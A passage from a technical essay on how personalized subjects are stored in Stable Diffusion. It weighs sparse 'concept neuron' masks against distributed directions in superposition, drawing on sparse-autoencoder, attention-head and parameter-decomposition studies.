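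Now add a subject C with the text vector (1, 0), which needs a change of (−1, 1). In two dimensions, C's vector has to be a mixture of A's and B's, and here it is $0.8c_A - 0.6c_B$. Any matrix that gives the first two subjects the right outputs must therefore give C

$$0.8 \times (1, 1) - 0.6 \times (1, -1) = (0.2,\ 1.4).$$

No choice of weights can avoid this. Adding C's own outer product to the matrix makes all three subjects wrong:

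| Subject | Change needed | Change after adding all three |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (0.2, 1.8) |
| B | (1, −1) | (1.6, −1.6) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (−0.8, 2.4) |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 text features, so it has far more room. The typical cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.036 for $d = 768$. One subject's outer product would then disturb another subject by about 3.6% of the intended change. If the model has stored $N$ subjects whose outputs are unrelated and equally large, the disturbances add up to about

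$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{768}}$$

of the intended change. This is 6% for four subjects and 36% for a hundred. The disturbance depends on how many subjects the weights store, even if the prompt names only one. A value matrix also has no ReLU to remove small errors, so later layers would have to do it.

With fewer than 768 subjects, interference is avoidable in principle. The text vectors don't have to be perpendicular, provided none of them is a mixture of the others. But if they aren't perpendicular, one has to solve for all the subjects together instead of adding up changes found separately. This may be why Liu and colleagues got better results by searching again inside the union.

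Six percent is too small to explain how much less often people recognized subjects in Cones's pictures of four subjects than in its pictures of one. Real text vectors are probably much less independent than random ones, and subjects also compete for attention and space in the picture.

The case for superposition proper rests on the thousands of things Stable Diffusion could already generate, not on the four new subjects. Those things presumably outnumber the model's 768 text features and 1,280 channels.

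### A mask can imitate a direction

The outer product changes every weight a little, but it can produce the same results for the subject as Cones, which changes a few weights a lot.

Suppose an output channel has four weights, (0.6, −0.4, 0.2, 0.8), and the subject's text vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The channel's value is 0.6, but it must be 0.2 to produce the subject. The spread-out solution reaches 0.2 by lowering every weight by 0.2, while the mask reaches it by deleting the last weight, which contributed 0.4. The two solutions differ in how they affect another word whose text vector, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), is perpendicular to the subject's.

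| Change | Value for the subject | Value for the other word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| All four weights lowered by 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last weight deleted | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The mask gives the subject the right value but also shifts an unrelated word.

In Stable Diffusion, there are many more possible masks. If Cones deletes 1.32% of the cross-attention weights, it removes about 10 of the 768 weights that feed each channel, and there are roughly $10^{22}$ ways to choose those 10. Some of these choices should produce a shift very close to the one required for the subject. Liu and colleagues could therefore be right that a small mask is enough, even if the model represents the cat as a direction spread over all the units.

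A sparse mask disturbs other words more than a change spread over all the weights. Suppose the 768 entries of the subject's text vector are all about the same size, and the subject needs a shift of $s$ in some channel. The best spread-out change shifts an unrelated word by about $s/\sqrt{768}$, or 3.6% of $s$. A change confined to $k$ weights uses only a small part of the text vector, so those weights have to change more, and the shift for an unrelated word grows to at least about $s/\sqrt{k}$. For $k = 10$, this estimate gives 32% of $s$, almost nine times the shift from the spread-out change.

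Real masks may do better, because the prior-preserving term in the loss discourages some of this damage, and text vectors may have a few large entries that make a mask more effective. The measurements also don't show that masks are worse in practice. Custom Diffusion and DreamBooth, which can spread their changes over many weights, scored slightly below Cones with four subjects. But nothing in ordinary training specifically favors the change that disturbs other words least.

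### Directions found inside image generators

The usual tool for finding feature directions is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a long list,

$$h \approx \sum_{\rho} s_\rho\, f_\rho,$$

where most of the strengths $s_\rho$ are zero. Each $f_\rho$ is a direction, and researchers look at the pictures in which its strength is high to see what it represents.

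Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Their best autoencoders represented 1,280-dimensional activations using 5,120 directions, with 160 active at each location. Adding or subtracting a single direction during generation changed the picture in recognizable ways. The directions also worked in standard SDXL without further training.

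They then compared these directions with single units, which makes this experiment the most relevant to concept neurons. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. They added the features that were strongest in the pig to the bunny run and removed some of the bunny's features. They then repeated this with single units from the feed-forward layers instead of features.

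Across 296 pairs in nine categories, edits using the features generally matched the new prompt more closely for a given amount of change to the picture. The one exception was deleting an object, which sometimes moved the object instead of removing it. Single units also achieved a good range of edits, and transferring the entire activation pattern without splitting it into features was highly effective. The comparison favors directions over units, but not by enough to show that units are useless. It also doesn't directly test single weights.

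In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used such features to remove learned concepts from a benchmark's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on 50 styles and 20 objects. For each concept, they looked for features that activated strongly when the prompt contained it and weakly otherwise. On average, 1.9 features per object were enough to tell the objects apart with high accuracy at most denoising steps.

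To remove a concept, they multiplied the strengths of its features by a negative number while the model was generating the picture. Classifiers then checked what was in the pictures:

| Concept removed | No longer recognized | Other concepts of the same kind recognized | Concepts of the other kind recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 96.76% | 98.70% | 98.10% |
| Object | 84.23% | 90.05% | 76.78% |

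Cywiński and Deja could remove six styles in a row with little damage to the rest. Objects were harder to remove cleanly. After an object was removed, classifiers recognized the right style in only 76.78% of pictures, compared with 99.59% for the best rival method.

The small number of features per object partly reflects the autoencoder's training data, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for something like a concept neuron (here a learned direction instead of one of the model's own units). The training prompts covered exactly these objects and styles, and the method was less accurate on concepts that the autoencoder had not seen. Even randomly chosen features classified the objects much better than chance, so information about an object isn't confined to the selected features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also points out that a sparse autoencoder trained without labels may spread one concept over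 several features.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to study when features take effect. Using features from the first step, they could predict roughly where objects would appear, with an average overlap of about 0.26 between predicted and actual regions. The model's own prediction of the picture showed nothing recognizable at that point.

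The effect of changing features depended on the stage of image generation. Early on, strengthening an object's features in one quarter of the picture moved a bee, a book or a dog there. In the middle stage, features for a cartoon look or for paintings changed the style, but the layout no longer responded. Near the end, only small details of texture changed. Using the cartoon feature in the early stage rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon.

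A subject has both a shape and a surface, so a single direction for "the user's cat" is probably too simple. The cat may need different directions at different layers and denoising steps, whereas Cones applies the same mask at every step.

Tinaz and colleagues describe superposition as the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder with more features than dimensions returns a long list of directions whether or not the model uses superposition, so the list alone can't confirm the assumption. The edits are better evidence because they show that some directions affect the picture. But all three groups studied concepts the model had already learned, such as pigs and cartoons, and none looked for the direction of a personalized subject.

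### Concepts as patterns over attention heads

In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2025) described concepts at the coarser level of attention heads. For each of 34 broad concepts, such as color, material or animals, they built a list of 128 numbers, one for the relevance of each cross-attention head in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to that concept.

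They chose example words for every concept and generated 2,100 images. At each step and for each head, they checked which concept's word attracted the most attention and added one to the head's entry in that concept's list. To test the lists, they weakened the heads one at a time by multiplying their attention maps by −2. When they started with the heads most relevant to material, a copper object stopped looking like copper after 11 heads. When they started with the least relevant heads, it kept looking like copper until they had weakened 71. A comparison with a random order also supported the lists.

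The lists were useful for steering the model. Stable Diffusion often generates the wrong meaning of a word that has two. For example, it may draw a fruit when the prompt is about an Apple device. Strengthening the heads listed for the intended concept and weakening those listed for the unintended one cut such mistakes from 63.0% to 15.9%.

This is good evidence that concepts share heads in different proportions, but not that they are in superposition, because 34 patterns fit easily into 128 dimensions. The concepts are also much broader than a subject, so the lists can't show whether the model uses different heads for two different cats.

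### Components that are not single weights

Sparse autoencoders decompose a model's activations but not its weights. The interpretability company Goodfire objects that such methods treat each layer's weights as a black box, observing only inputs and outputs. Since 2025, researchers have therefore tried to split the weights themselves into meaningful parts. This is closer to what Liu and colleagues wanted from concept neurons, except that a part doesn't have to be a set of individual weights.

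Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all the weights of a network as one long vector and look for component vectors that add up to it. The network should need as few components as possible to process any one input, and each component should be as simple as possible. A component can have nonzero entries anywhere, so two components can use the same weights.

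The method has worked on toy networks. In the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, it largely recovered a separate component for each feature, even though the features share units. But Apollo Research, which published the paper, reports that the results took a lot of tuning and that the components still mixed some mechanisms.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) makes the search cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into outer products,

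$$W_{ij} \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_{ic}V_{cj},$$

and grouping those that tend to be active together. $C$ can be larger than the number of rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

The changes $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ in the two-subject example are outer products of this form. Successfully decomposing their sum would give one component per subject, each involving all four weights. Searching for individual weights could not separate the subjects this way, because no weight belongs to only one of them.

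The matrix alone isn't enough to find it either. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into outer products, uses perpendicular directions and ranks the pieces by size. For the sum of the two changes, $\Delta^\top\Delta$ is twice the identity matrix, so both pieces are equally large and any pair of perpendicular text directions gives a valid decomposition. Identifying A and B requires the text vectors that occur in prompts.

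In May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues took this work further in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by decomposing a small language model. They compare their method to singular value decomposition, except that it uses more pieces than the matrix has dimensions and chooses each piece for its effects on the rest of the network.

Vigouroux and Sharkey's method in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* may be the most promising variant for a personalized subject. It finds only the components that process selected inputs and leaves everything else to one large catch-all component. They report that it recovers reproducible circuits in language models. It could be used to look for a cat's components in a personalized image generator by selecting prompts that contain "V* cat", but the published tests were on toy models and language models.

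### Where the two accounts disagree

In the strong form of the neuron account, each subject has its own weights, whereas in the direction account, subjects share weights and interference depends on the angles between their directions. The two accounts predict different results in several experiments.

| Experiment | Separate neurons | Shared directions | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the sets of two unrelated subjects | Little or no overlap | Any amount of overlap | 2.42% for Cones in one layer, 0.24 on average for CNS |
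| Combine two similar subjects | Little mixing | More mixing than for unrelated subjects | Two dogs mixed in Cones |
| Store more subjects | No harm while sets stay separate | Gradual harm to all of them | CNS needs protection for shared weights |
| Repeat the search for one subject | The same weights | Different weights with the same effect | Not reported for Cones |
| Train equally many random weights | Failure | Success, but more damage to other words | Lower scores on both measures for CNS |
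| Rotate the channels, then search again | Larger or worse masks | Equally good masks | Not reported |

The overlap figures are the least useful of these. Overlap far above chance, as in CNS, counts against fully separate neurons, but the direction account is compatible with almost any amount of overlap because it doesn't assume that interference depends on shared weights. The selection rule also affects the overlap, since CNS will select similar weights for similar captions under either account.

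Similarity between subjects is a better test, and the few results available favor directions. Cones mixed up two dogs, and Liao and colleagues saw attributes move from one subject to another in CNS, which they fixed by specifying where each subject should appear. A supporter of separate neurons could answer that similar subjects also share more neurons. Separating the two explanations would require comparing pairs of subjects whose neuron sets overlap equally but whose text vectors are at different angles.

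If each subject used a separate 1.32% of the weights, about 75 subjects would fill the attention layers. Nobody appears to have tested Cones with close to that many. Liao and colleagues tracked the likeness of the first subject while CNS learned others. The likeness hardly fell with the full method, but fell more when they dropped the penalty on changing shared weights, as one would expect if subjects share weights. It also fell more when they trained random weights, or all the key and value weights.

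In the random control in CNS, the selected weights beat random ones, which we would expect whether subjects are stored in concept neurons or as directions. CNS tends to select weights with large text features, so it can produce the shift that a subject needs with smaller changes. These should disturb other words less than changes to random weights do.

Repeated searches would be more informative, provided researchers compare the effects of the masks as well as the masks themselves. Suppose two searches for the same cat, run with different random noise, select mostly different weights, but both masks change the keys and values for "V* cat" in nearly the same direction. Then the direction is stable, and the individual weights are interchangeable ways of producing it. If the searches instead keep selecting the same weights, and select them less often for another cat, the neuron account has much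 stronger support. Repeated searches for memorized images found agreement above chance, but most of it was not specific to the image.

The rotation experiment tests whether single weights are a sensible thing to look for at all. Elhage and colleagues point out that it only makes sense to interpret individual units if something in the network makes their axes special, such as a ReLU applied to each unit separately. Feed-forward layers have such a step. Keys and values don't. If $R$ is a rotation of the channels within one attention head, then

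$$(QR)(KR)^\top = QRR^\top K^\top = QK^\top,$$

so rotating the queries and keys together leaves every attention map unchanged. One can rotate the values too and undo it in the matrix that follows. The rotated model draws exactly the same pictures from the same prompts and noise, but its key and value matrices contain different numbers. What was a single deleted weight in the original model becomes a change to an entire row of 40 to 160 weights in the rotated one.

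Training could still have made the original axes special in some less obvious way, for example because optimizers such as Adam adjust each weight separately. Running the Cones search on a rotated copy of Stable Diffusion would test this, and would take little more than the usual 1,000 training steps. If the search found an equally small mask that generated the cat equally well, the original concept neurons would be the result of an arbitrary choice of axes.
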